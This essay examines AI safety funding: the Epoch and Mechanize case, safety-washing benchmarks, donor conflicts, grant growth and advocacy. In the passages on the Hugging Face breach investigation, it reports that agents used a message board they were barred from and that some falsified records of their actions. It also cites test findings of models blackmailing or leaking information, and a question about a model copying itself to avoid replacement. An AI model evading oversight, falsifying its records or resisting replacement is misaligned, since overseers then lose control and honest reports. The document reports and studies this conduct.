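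Both sides could be right, because the critic was judging the past and the defender's last argument is about the future. When few investors took AI seriously, an introduction to the right one could affect whether a company got started. One more engineer makes much less difference to an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The risk of creating a new AI company was therefore a better reason for funders to hold back in 2016 than it is now.

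The risk from ideas has not shrunk in the same way, because a method that makes equipment 1% more productive is worth more to companies that own more of it. But the companies also have many more researchers looking for such methods, so they are more likely to find one soon without help from a safety grant. The risk is greatest when an idea is unusual and the companies would probably not have found it for years.

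Habryka expects field-building programmes to do harm if they mostly lead people into jobs that reward building more powerful AI, and to do good if they lead people into jobs where they help others understand what is happening. By this standard, a fellowship whose graduates mostly want to join AI companies deserves more suspicion than one that trains people to advise governments, even if both call their work AI safety.

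### Mechanize

In April 2025 three employees of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts progress in AI, left to start Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise tasks such as adding a feature to a program or fixing a bug. It grades their work, and AI developers use the grades to train the models. Its customers are the leading AI companies, and its long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy.

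*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported on the angry reaction to one of the founders, Tamay Besiroglu. Many people in AI safety were upset for a different reason. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch, and Epoch had asked for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, so they felt that money meant to reduce the danger from AI had helped train people who were now trying to speed up AI.

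Mechanize's products could speed up AI progress significantly. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that major capability gains are coming from using more computing power for reinforcement learning, the kind of training these simulations are for. Investors also expect the company to matter. They valued it at $500 million when it raised $9.1 million in April 2026, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*.

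It is less clear that the grants to Epoch caused any of this. Mechanize's founders had doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, and believed that automating work would make people much richer. They could have started a similar company without working at Epoch, and AI developers with billions to spend could have built more simulations themselves. But Epoch gave its staff experience in measuring what AI can do, a reputation, and a chance to meet each other. If that got Mechanize started a year sooner, the harm is whatever the company's simulations added to AI progress in that year, which is probably far less than a year of progress.

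Epoch also produced the research its donors had paid for. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and that on balance he supported faster development. But he pointed out that people much more worried than he is rely heavily on Epoch's work. For example, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI develops dangerously fast, relies heavily on it. The grants' effects therefore include better forecasts for people trying to prevent a catastrophe, as well as whatever Epoch's research contributed to Mechanize.

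One commenter asked whether an organisation should offer to return unspent donations if its views change. In early 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, which is long enough for people to change their minds about a field that moves as fast as AI. A funder could pay in shorter instalments, but grantees would have less protection if the money suddenly stopped, as it did when FTX collapsed.

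A funder could also refuse to support researchers who doubt that AI is dangerous. Asking what staff believe seems reasonable when a group trains people to work on safety, but it would be a mistake with a forecasting group, because people outside AI safety would be unlikely to trust forecasts from researchers who had to reach a certain conclusion to keep their funding.

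## Safety-washing

Safety research can mislead people in at least two ways, both of which are forms of safety-washing. Some research that donors fund as safety work mostly measures or improves how capable a model is. Other research is sound, but a company uses it to persuade the public and lawmakers that its products are safer than they are.

Capability research mislabelled as safety research mostly wastes a donor's money, because AI companies would have made their models more capable anyway. False reassurance can do harm even when the safety research behind it is good, if it leads a government to drop a rule that would have improved safety more than the research did.

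### How Ren and colleagues measured capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether better scores on safety benchmarks reflect safer models or just more capable ones. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

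They then combined each model's 12 results into a single capability score. A plain average would count every benchmark equally. Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination on which the models differ most. If B is the table of standardised results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and w is the list of weights, the capability scores are

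B × w

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Of the models listed, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and a tiny version of Qwen scored −7.56.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. They gave these correlations as percentages, with −100% meaning exactly the reverse order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model. The general benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

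| What a good score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives helpful answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
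| Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoids seeking power and doing harm in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Researchers use QuALITY and GPQA, which look odd in a list of safety benchmarks, to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

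Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could train a bigger model, score better on TruthfulQA and announce progress on truthfulness. This would not work with the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, on which more capable models did worse.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject being measured. The Brier score and RMS calibration error both measure how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, and RMS calibration error at only 20.1%. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so a more accurate model does better on it even if its confidence is no better calibrated.

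Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had misused a bias test called BBQ. The test uses ambiguous questions to measure bias, and its designers added questions whose answers are in the text as a comparison. Results on these comprehension questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one cause of safety-washing, because researchers can describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders. They don't estimate how often this happens. Their results show that it would be easy to do, but a count of mislabelled grants would be stronger evidence against extra funding.

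### What later studies changed

The models in the 2024 study are out of date, but its main warning has held up fairly well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. For ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, benchmarks on the same subject correlated more strongly with capability than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models did worse. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

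Ren and colleagues found that most bias benchmarks were only weakly related to capability. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on one bias benchmark, BBQ, followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. Both studies could be right, since a bias benchmark can be weakly related to capability and even more weakly related to other bias benchmarks. An example from BBQ suggests why accuracy on it follows reasoning. The model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

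They also found that benchmarks with the same format ranked models more similarly than benchmarks on the same subject did. This may explain some of the high correlations in the 2024 study, because many of its general benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, as were QuALITY and GPQA. It can't explain all of them, because MT-Bench scores also correlated closely with capability, even though MT-Bench uses a language model to grade free-form answers.

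Capability is a poorer guide to how safely AI agents behave. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests were better at completing ordinary tasks (a correlation of 60%), but more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −44% with safe behaviour). Knowledge scores had little correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (8%). In a larger sample of about 40 models, the two safety correlations changed to −16% and 34%, so neither is very reliable. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as capability.

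Ren and colleagues recommended designing benchmarks that separate safety from capability, and at least one attempt seems to have worked. According to *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), scores on MASK, a later test of honesty, do not rise with general capability. TruthfulQA's high correlation with capability was therefore a fault of that benchmark, not a reason to think that honesty improves automatically with capability.

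Studies also disagree about whether "safety" is a single property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three separate abilities. The ability measured by TruthfulQA was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refused requests. *Pressure Reveals Character*, by contrast, found that 37 kinds of behaviour tended to improve or worsen together. Funders should be wary of any single safety score until these results are reconciled.

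### When a correlated benchmark still matters

Cars have become faster and safer since 1960, so their crash-test results would correlate with top speed. Crash tests still measure whether passengers survive, and the engineers who developed airbags saved lives.

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), by adamk, Ren and colleagues, made a similar point about AI. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so successful safety work could produce a high correlation between capability and safety. A co-author agreed that the correlations do not show an intrinsic link and might not last, but defended them as a first step towards identifying which problems will remain as models improve.

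If a safety problem will shrink anyway as models become more capable, a donor's grant mostly makes the improvement come sooner, however serious the problem is. But a correlation between capability and safety rankings doesn't show whether even the best model is safe enough. A model could come first on a test of medical advice and still give dangerous answers to one patient in fifty. Improvement from capability alone might also come too late for people using the models now.

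Safety research can also use a capability benchmark to study something other than capability. For example, researchers might have two AI advisers give a non-expert opposite answers to a GPQA science question, then measure how often the non-expert picks the right one. A more capable adviser might lead the non-expert to choose wrongly more often by arguing well for the wrong answer, so the benchmark's correlation with capability doesn't undermine the experiment. Ren and colleagues counter that much research on supervising advanced AI has in practice become a way to improve models' mathematics and question-answering. A funder would have to read the proposal to tell whether the work would study supervision or improve capabilities.

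A low correlation with capability isn't a sign of a benchmark's quality either, since a benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would also show almost no correlation.

### How a sound result becomes false reassurance

Suppose a donor pays a nonprofit to test a company's new model, and the nonprofit accurately reports that the model refused 95% of a set of harmful requests. The company announces that outside experts have tested the model's safety. A lawmaker who was planning to require such tests hears that companies already do them and settles for a weaker bill.

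The loss from that weaker bill could outweigh the benefit of the test. As an invented example, if the original bill would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and the announcement made it two percentage points less likely to pass, the expected loss is 0.02 percentage points. The test does net good only if it reduces the risk by more than that.

Benchmark results are easy to overstate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers already understood. About 79% relied on pass or fail rates, which count a rude answer and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 34% came with a statement of which risks they left out.

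Many benchmarks also ask a model how it would behave rather than observing its behaviour. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. An agent at a company might learn of its replacement from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and could respond in many ways besides yes or no. They accept that nobody yet knows how well answers to such questions predict an agent's behaviour. A company that cites the answers as evidence that its agents are safe is assuming that the answers predict what the agents will do.

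Parts of this process have been documented. Google DeepMind used BBQ to make a claim that the benchmark's designers had not intended. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, complained that people worried about AI had been "far too placated" by the existence of safety teams at leading AI companies. If so, the teams reassured even people who were already alarmed, though this reassurance came from the companies' own spending.

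None of these cases shows a donor's grant leading to a weaker law. When New York weakened its AI safety bill, the bill's sponsor blamed company lobbying and did not mention safety research. Some grants could plausibly do harm by giving false reassurance, but the evidence is too limited to say that this harm has cancelled out much of the good that safety funding does.

### Money from people who own AI shares

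False reassurance would be harder to correct if the people paying for outside research had a stake in the AI companies. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on their stock market value.

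One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum fears that donors from Anthropic, whose founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, will share the company's assumptions. These donors may believe that enough talent and money can make very advanced AI safe within a few years, and that building more advanced systems helps researchers learn how to make them safe. They would then fund a lot of technical research but very little campaigning to stop AI development. The critic expects the researchers to avoid upsetting the industry, and AI companies to point to those researchers as proof that the companies take safety seriously.

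This could happen without anyone ordering it. A charity that wants a grant can see which proposals succeed, and a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to be tactful about the company.

Another forum member agreed that the new money would probably favour technical work but thought the research was still worth doing, and suggested that individual donors give to lobbying and advocacy groups instead. Extra technical grants don't take money from campaigners, and would hurt them only by drawing away their staff or helping companies argue against them.

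The evidence so far only partly supports the critic. Anthropic's charitable fund can't spend its shares on lobbying, but the company's employees have seemed to favour political candidates who want stricter rules. However, someone can want stricter rules for AI companies and still be unwilling to pay for a campaign to close them down. Tax law also restricts what foundations can give to political work, so an emphasis on research doesn't always show loyalty to a company.

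### Redwood's investigation at OpenAI

Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Since Coefficient Giving's main donor had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, any influence from the funder would more likely have made Redwood too harsh on OpenAI than too lenient.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of an investigation at OpenAI. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, under contract to METR, spent six days there. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed in advance that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The investigators could say whether OpenAI had made any important unacknowledged removals, and they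 reported that it had not.

METR felt some pressure because it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. It admits that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR had refused OpenAI's money, but it was still not independent of the company because it needed OpenAI's permission to see anything.

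Readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, had harsher criticisms. OpenAI had limited the investigators to seven questions and a few weeks of events, and they could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. To get through the records in time, they relied heavily on OpenAI's own models, one of which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, the AI's analysis played down plainly malicious behaviour. One reader praised the investigators' work but complained that OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an independent investigation without allowing a truly independent one.

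But the investigation wasn't very reassuring. OpenAI mentioned the outside assessment in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and said that METR and Redwood would publish their own findings. These ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mowshowitz had found OpenAI's account disappointing and short on self-criticism. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he called the outside report more alarming than he had thought possible. According to that report, about 1,200 agents shared a message board they were not supposed to have, and some worked out how to falsify the records of what they had done.

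METR then asked for more scrutiny. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers misbehaving, and that it wanted outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. A group helping OpenAI calm the public would be very unlikely to ask for this.

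Limited access was therefore better than none in this case. It might not be if a company chose narrow questions because it expected comforting answers. The usefulness of the right to publish depends on what the company lets investigators see.

Several funders would protect a group that displeased one of them, but less so if they all owned shares in the same company. For example, a group funded by Anthropic's staff and its early investors Moskovitz and Tallinn might hesitate to criticise Anthropic despite having three sources of money. It could criticise Anthropic more safely with one large donor who had no stake in AI.

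### What a funder can check before paying

To avoid paying for mislabelled capability research, a funder can ask applicants how their results would differ from those of a model that was simply more capable. Suppose that among existing models, each extra point on a capability score comes with five more points on an honesty test. If a method raises a model's honesty by 12 points and its capability by two, higher capability would account for about ten of the 12, and only the other two would be a sign of progress on safety. A simpler check is to compare the same model with and without the new method and confirm that its general abilities have stayed about the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such rules voluntarily, but a funder can write them into a grant.

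The funder can also check how well a trivial strategy would score. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Testing a method in more than one format would guard against the problem that Desai and colleagues found. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the designer of a new benchmark can test some of the same models on it and compare the results fairly cheaply.

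These checks work only for research that produces scores. For other research, such as studies of how models work internally, a funder has to rely on experts, who often disagree about which proposals are good.

False reassurance depends less on the research than on the agreement between the researchers and the company, which a funder can ask to see before making a grant. The agreement should specify who chooses the questions, what the company can remove, whether the researchers can disclose removals, and whether they can still publish if the company ends the arrangement. METR's requests for outside leadership and access to the models are a good standard. The funder can also ask what the company could truthfully announce after a good result. If that announcement would mislead people, the grant can require the researchers to publish a list of what they did not test and to correct the company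 in public if it overstates their findings.

A funder could also promise to keep paying a group that loses access to a company because it published bad news. The staff would keep their jobs but could no longer see inside the company. One of the critics on LessWrong therefore wanted laws requiring companies to accept outside investigators after serious incidents.

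## What happened when funding grew

The growth in funding since 2024 provides a rough test of some of these worries. Coefficient Giving doubled its AI safety grants in 2025 and expects to almost triple them in 2026, and several smaller funders have grown just as fast. If the field had already run out of good uses for money, the newer grants should look clearly worse than the older ones.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives combined totals for technical safety, security and field-building, while the organization's annual letter counts only technical grants. The other figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, which runs a website where donors choose among public proposals.

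| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety only | $46 million | $157 million | No figure |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Longview Philanthropy, AI | About $30 million | $60 million | Aimed for $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41 million | $35 million | $64 million |
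| Long-Term Future Fund | $5–6 million | $1.2 million | Closed in August |

Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, averaging less than $800,000. As its funding has grown further in 2026, Coefficient Giving has relied more on very large grants. It committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

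The field will not spend all of this money in 2026. Redwood Research's latest grant, of more than $70 million, covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI covers three. Some of the money will also go toward paying existing staff more, since Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to offer higher salaries as well as buy more computing.

### Whether the 2025 grants were as good

*Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) reports that the technical team tripled its staff in a year and that its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million (the letter's figures are slightly higher). Mendel, who makes these grants, wrote that the team thought their impact per dollar had "stayed about the same" for both the best and the weakest grants. If returns were logarithmic, the value of an additional dollar would have fallen by more than two-thirds.

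This may be because new grantmakers opened up new areas. A colleague said that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in theory and interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because nobody else knew those areas as well. A grantmaker who starts on a neglected area can choose from better unfunded projects than one who joins a crowded area.

Grantmakers can also improve the projects they fund. Jason Gross, a researcher, asked Mendel for $10,000 to pay for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million to try something bigger. The two then founded Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written software is correct. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Investors later valued Theorem highly, though that is better evidence that it may make money than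 that it will make AI safer.

Still, the judgement about impact per dollar is weak evidence. The people who made it were assessing their own grants, and Mendel published no scores or method. The post was also a job advertisement, and applicants are more likely to want the job if they think an extra grantmaker will do as much good as the last one. Mendel had joined only about a year earlier, so he can't have seen much of the 2024 grantmaking at first hand. Many of the 2025 grants were only months old, so the team could judge how promising they looked but not what they had achieved.

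The sample of grantmakers was also tiny. The team had three grant investigators when Mendel wrote, so it had probably grown from one. Growing from three to nine might have quite different results.

A critic who had spoken to the funder three times thought that most of its grantmakers lacked a deep understanding of the hardest technical problems. The critic believed that hiring one person with that understanding could roughly double the amount of "really well directed dollars". If that is right, impact per dollar may have been steady because it was low in both years.

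Coefficient Giving could run a better test by asking outsiders to score a mix of proposals from 2024 and 2025 without telling them the year of each. Experts disagree a lot about individual proposals, but their average scores over a few hundred might reveal a large drop in quality. The test still would not show what an extra $100 million would have done in 2024, when AI models were less advanced.

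### An admission that spending was too slow

The funder committed roughly $50 million to technical research in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) concluded that "that rate of spending was too slow". About half of the technical team's money went to tests of what AI agents can do. The US and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests to check whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

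Berger gave two main reasons for the slow pace. The first was that the funder had struggled to hire qualified senior people and had failed to find an outside expert to run the technical programme. The second was that it had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants and had been too slow to notice that progress in AI was making such research more productive.

That disappointment is the plainest reply to the critics. The funder held back because it expected more money to do little good, and its chief executive, Berger, now thinks that belief had become outdated. Berger had less reason to exaggerate than Mendel did, since the admission was embarrassing. But the admission concerns the years just before 2025, and the funder may have been right to be disappointed when it first reached that view.

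Coefficient Giving has also underestimated how much it could give. In March 2026, Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations instead. By September, its AI giving was on course to nearly triple. Either the field could use far more money than its main funder had thought six months earlier, or the funder had lowered its standards.

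### Faster decisions and longer queues

Some evidence suggests that the standard for funding became easier to meet. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

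Most grants therefore get less scrutiny than they did a year ago. This may do little harm for clearly strong proposals, since experts can hardly rank those anyway. Less scrutiny is riskier for very large grants, because a second reviewer who spots a serious problem with a $160 million grant can save more money than the technical team gave away in 2025.

Proposals still had to wait, even with quicker decisions. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) recalled regularly seeing plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or sit in a queue for too long. Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals on AI governance to give its staff more time to create new organisations, though Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he would rather have had the staff to do both.

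Other funders struggled too. Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic research, had planned to choose winners from two calls for proposals in the summer but had announced none by November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round suffered delays and confusion, and some applications its evaluators recommended went no further. The fund, which recommended 115 grants in that round, also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for advice on 30–35 proposed grants because people disagreed about whether those grants would do more good than harm. So evaluators do worry about negative returns, although a disputed grant may still turn out well.

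These delays suggest a shortage of grantmakers rather than of uses for money. For small grants, however, money was sometimes short. In July 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, although its reviewers had endorsed 91.

A field can also rebuild its grantmaking capacity quickly, as happened with small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100–200 grants a year, mostly to individuals and new groups, but made only 20 in 2025. BlueDot Impact, which had mainly run courses, began making grants at scale in 2026. By November it had made almost 1,300, worth about $9 million in total, and decisions in its two main programmes took 5 and 12 days on average. Moving this fast is less risky for BlueDot than for a funder making $20 million grants, because a mistake on a grant of a few thousand dollars wastes little money.

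### Why an outside donor's dollar might go further

Coefficient Giving says it can find outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones, partly because some groups need donors with different politics or from other countries. It also expects new donors to make up for some of its own mistakes.

Another part of the explanation is that many groups want only a minority of their money to come from any one donor. For such a group, a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more. Suppose that Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and the group does g units. An outside dollar then brings the group two dollars, worth 2g, but takes one dollar away from Good Ventures' marginal grants. The outside dollar is therefore worth

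2g − 1

A multiple of 2 requires the group to be only 1.5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, and a multiple of 5 requires it to be three times as good. The rest of the outside donor's advantage comes from not being Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving published no calculation to support its claim. But if the claim is even roughly right, low returns on Good Ventures' next dollar might only show that the field had too much money from one source, and would not show that it had enough money overall.

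The advantage should shrink as other donors arrive. Excluding Coefficient Giving, the funders Manifund lists gave at least $157 million in 2025 and expected to give about $850 million in 2026. These figures overstate the amount of new independent money, because funders sometimes pass money to one another and Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. About $250 million of the 2026 total would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which has yet to publish a list of its AI grants. That money is also of little use to a group whose job is to scrutinise OpenAI.

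### Research and lobbying

Field-wide averages hide large differences between kinds of work. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted nearly $40 million to MATS, $36.6 million to Redwood Research and $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact. FAR.AI, another research group, raised more than $30 million from several funders. A donor adviser who listed these grants on the Effective Altruism Forum contrasted them with spending on lobbying, writing that the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000 in 2025 while the AI industry spent over $100 million.

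Both numbers have a source, but the comparison is unfair. The $310,000 is what one group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, spent on lobbying. Other safety groups lobby too, and a former advocate says that one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has the biggest team. The $100 million is what 11 large technology companies spent on lobbying the federal government, and companies of that size also lobby on issues such as tax and competition law.

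A fairer comparison still shows the industry outspending advocates. The former advocate guessed that AI safety advocacy received about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all spending on AI safety, though the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI issues in the first nine months of 2025, or about $123 million a year. The ratio is then about six to one, rather than more than 300 to one. This estimate is rough, because it leaves out companies' own lobbyists and some of the firms' clients may have wanted stricter rules.

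American law helps explain why donors favour research. Donors can get a tax deduction for giving to ordinary charities, called 501(c)(3)s, but these charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. Groups called 501(c)(4)s can lobby without limit, but gifts to them aren't deductible. Private foundations such as Good Ventures face tight restrictions on funding lobbying and have to monitor how a 501(c)(4) uses their money, so they usually give to charities instead.

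Individuals are freer to fund lobbying, but they get no tax deduction for it. The donor adviser calculates that someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity gets back about $341,000 in federal tax. For the same personal cost, that person could give about $659,000 to a lobbying group. Lobbying would therefore have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity.

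The law can't be the whole explanation, because charities that campaign within the legal limits are short of money too. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), by an individual donor, describes policy and advocacy as "much more neglected" than technical research. It lists several campaigning charities that could use more money, including PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress. The donor wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, and admits to being unqualified to evaluate policy groups. A funder who thinks such a ban is a mistake would prefer to leave the funding gap unfilled.

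Advocacy is also where extra money could most easily backfire. Berger noted that a well-organised lobby against AI safety rules emerged in 2024 and that the first version of a Californian safety bill had provoked at least some influential opponents, and wondered whether safety advocates had made avoidable mistakes. The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings with congressional staff in its two years. A former employee accepts that the center hired too quickly and that its errors contributed to its closure, but found nobody who thought it had done more harm than good.

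Additional money for a well-funded research group is likely to do modest good, while advocacy funding could do much more good or could set the cause back. Mendel's team made only technical grants, so its experience provides almost no evidence about whether advocacy could have used more money.

### Whether early restraint caused the shortage

Coefficient Giving expects much more money to reach AI safety in the next few years and wants to expand the field before it arrives. It argues that organisations take time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

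The same was true in 2016, and this is the most serious objection to the claim that the field could not have used more money. Today's donors depend on evaluators, founders and managers, most of whom needed years of experience in the field. If earlier spending would have produced more of these people, then the decision to spend less partly caused the shortage that people now cite to justify it.

Some of the funder's history fits this account. Before the expansion, one of its grantmakers wrote that the technical team had not had time to open application forms or get to know academics who could work on safety. Hazell points out that the number of people working in the field depends on how many grantmakers can fund them. Yet the funder only doubled its grantmaking staff for catastrophic risks between 2019 and 2022, and Hazell thinks it probably hired too slowly. When it offered Mendel a job in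 2024, it told him it had no other candidate left. Mendel explains that most people who knew the field well enough had settled into other jobs, which would have mattered less if more people had had that knowledge.

The other view is that the field grew because AI improved. Coefficient Giving says its early grants were "highly speculative" and that it lacked both people to fund and a clear idea of what to fund. More money in 2016 could not have bought experiments on models that did not exist yet. Coefficient Giving also says AI progress significantly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety. Many potential founders now work at AI companies, where they gained experience without donor funding.

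A rough calculation with invented numbers combines the two views. Suppose a field has 40 experienced people in 2017, and with proper funding they train enough others for their number to grow by 25% a year. Donors either fund this growth from the start or wait until 2022. In the second row of the table, 60 more people a year also become experienced from 2022 onwards because they became interested in AI, whatever donors did earlier.

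| Where experienced people come from | In 2026, if funded from 2017 | In 2026, if funded from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Training within the field | 298 | 98 |
| Training, plus 60 newcomers a year | 538 | 338 |

Waiting leaves the field with two-thirds fewer experienced people if it can grow only by training its own. If AI progress also brings in newcomers, the proportional loss is 37%, but the field is still 200 people short.

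Early restraint probably explains the shortage of grantmakers better than it explains any shortage of researchers. A good machine-learning engineer can start useful safety research within months, so companies and universities can supply many of the researchers the field failed to train. An outsider would find it much harder to judge a grant application, because that takes knowledge of who has done good work and which ideas have already failed.

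But avoiding this might not have taken much money. Coefficient Giving's first grant to the programme that became MATS was only $250,000. A funder with billions could have made dozens of similar grants without taking much from malaria nets or chicken welfare, though it would have needed more staff to find them. This is evidence that the field could have used more help, but also that dividing money between causes was not what held AI safety back.

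People also picked out MATS as a success in hindsight, so a fair estimate of what more early grants would have achieved would have to count the similar grants from 2019 that came to nothing. Faster growth in those years would also have raised the risk of helping to start another AI company.
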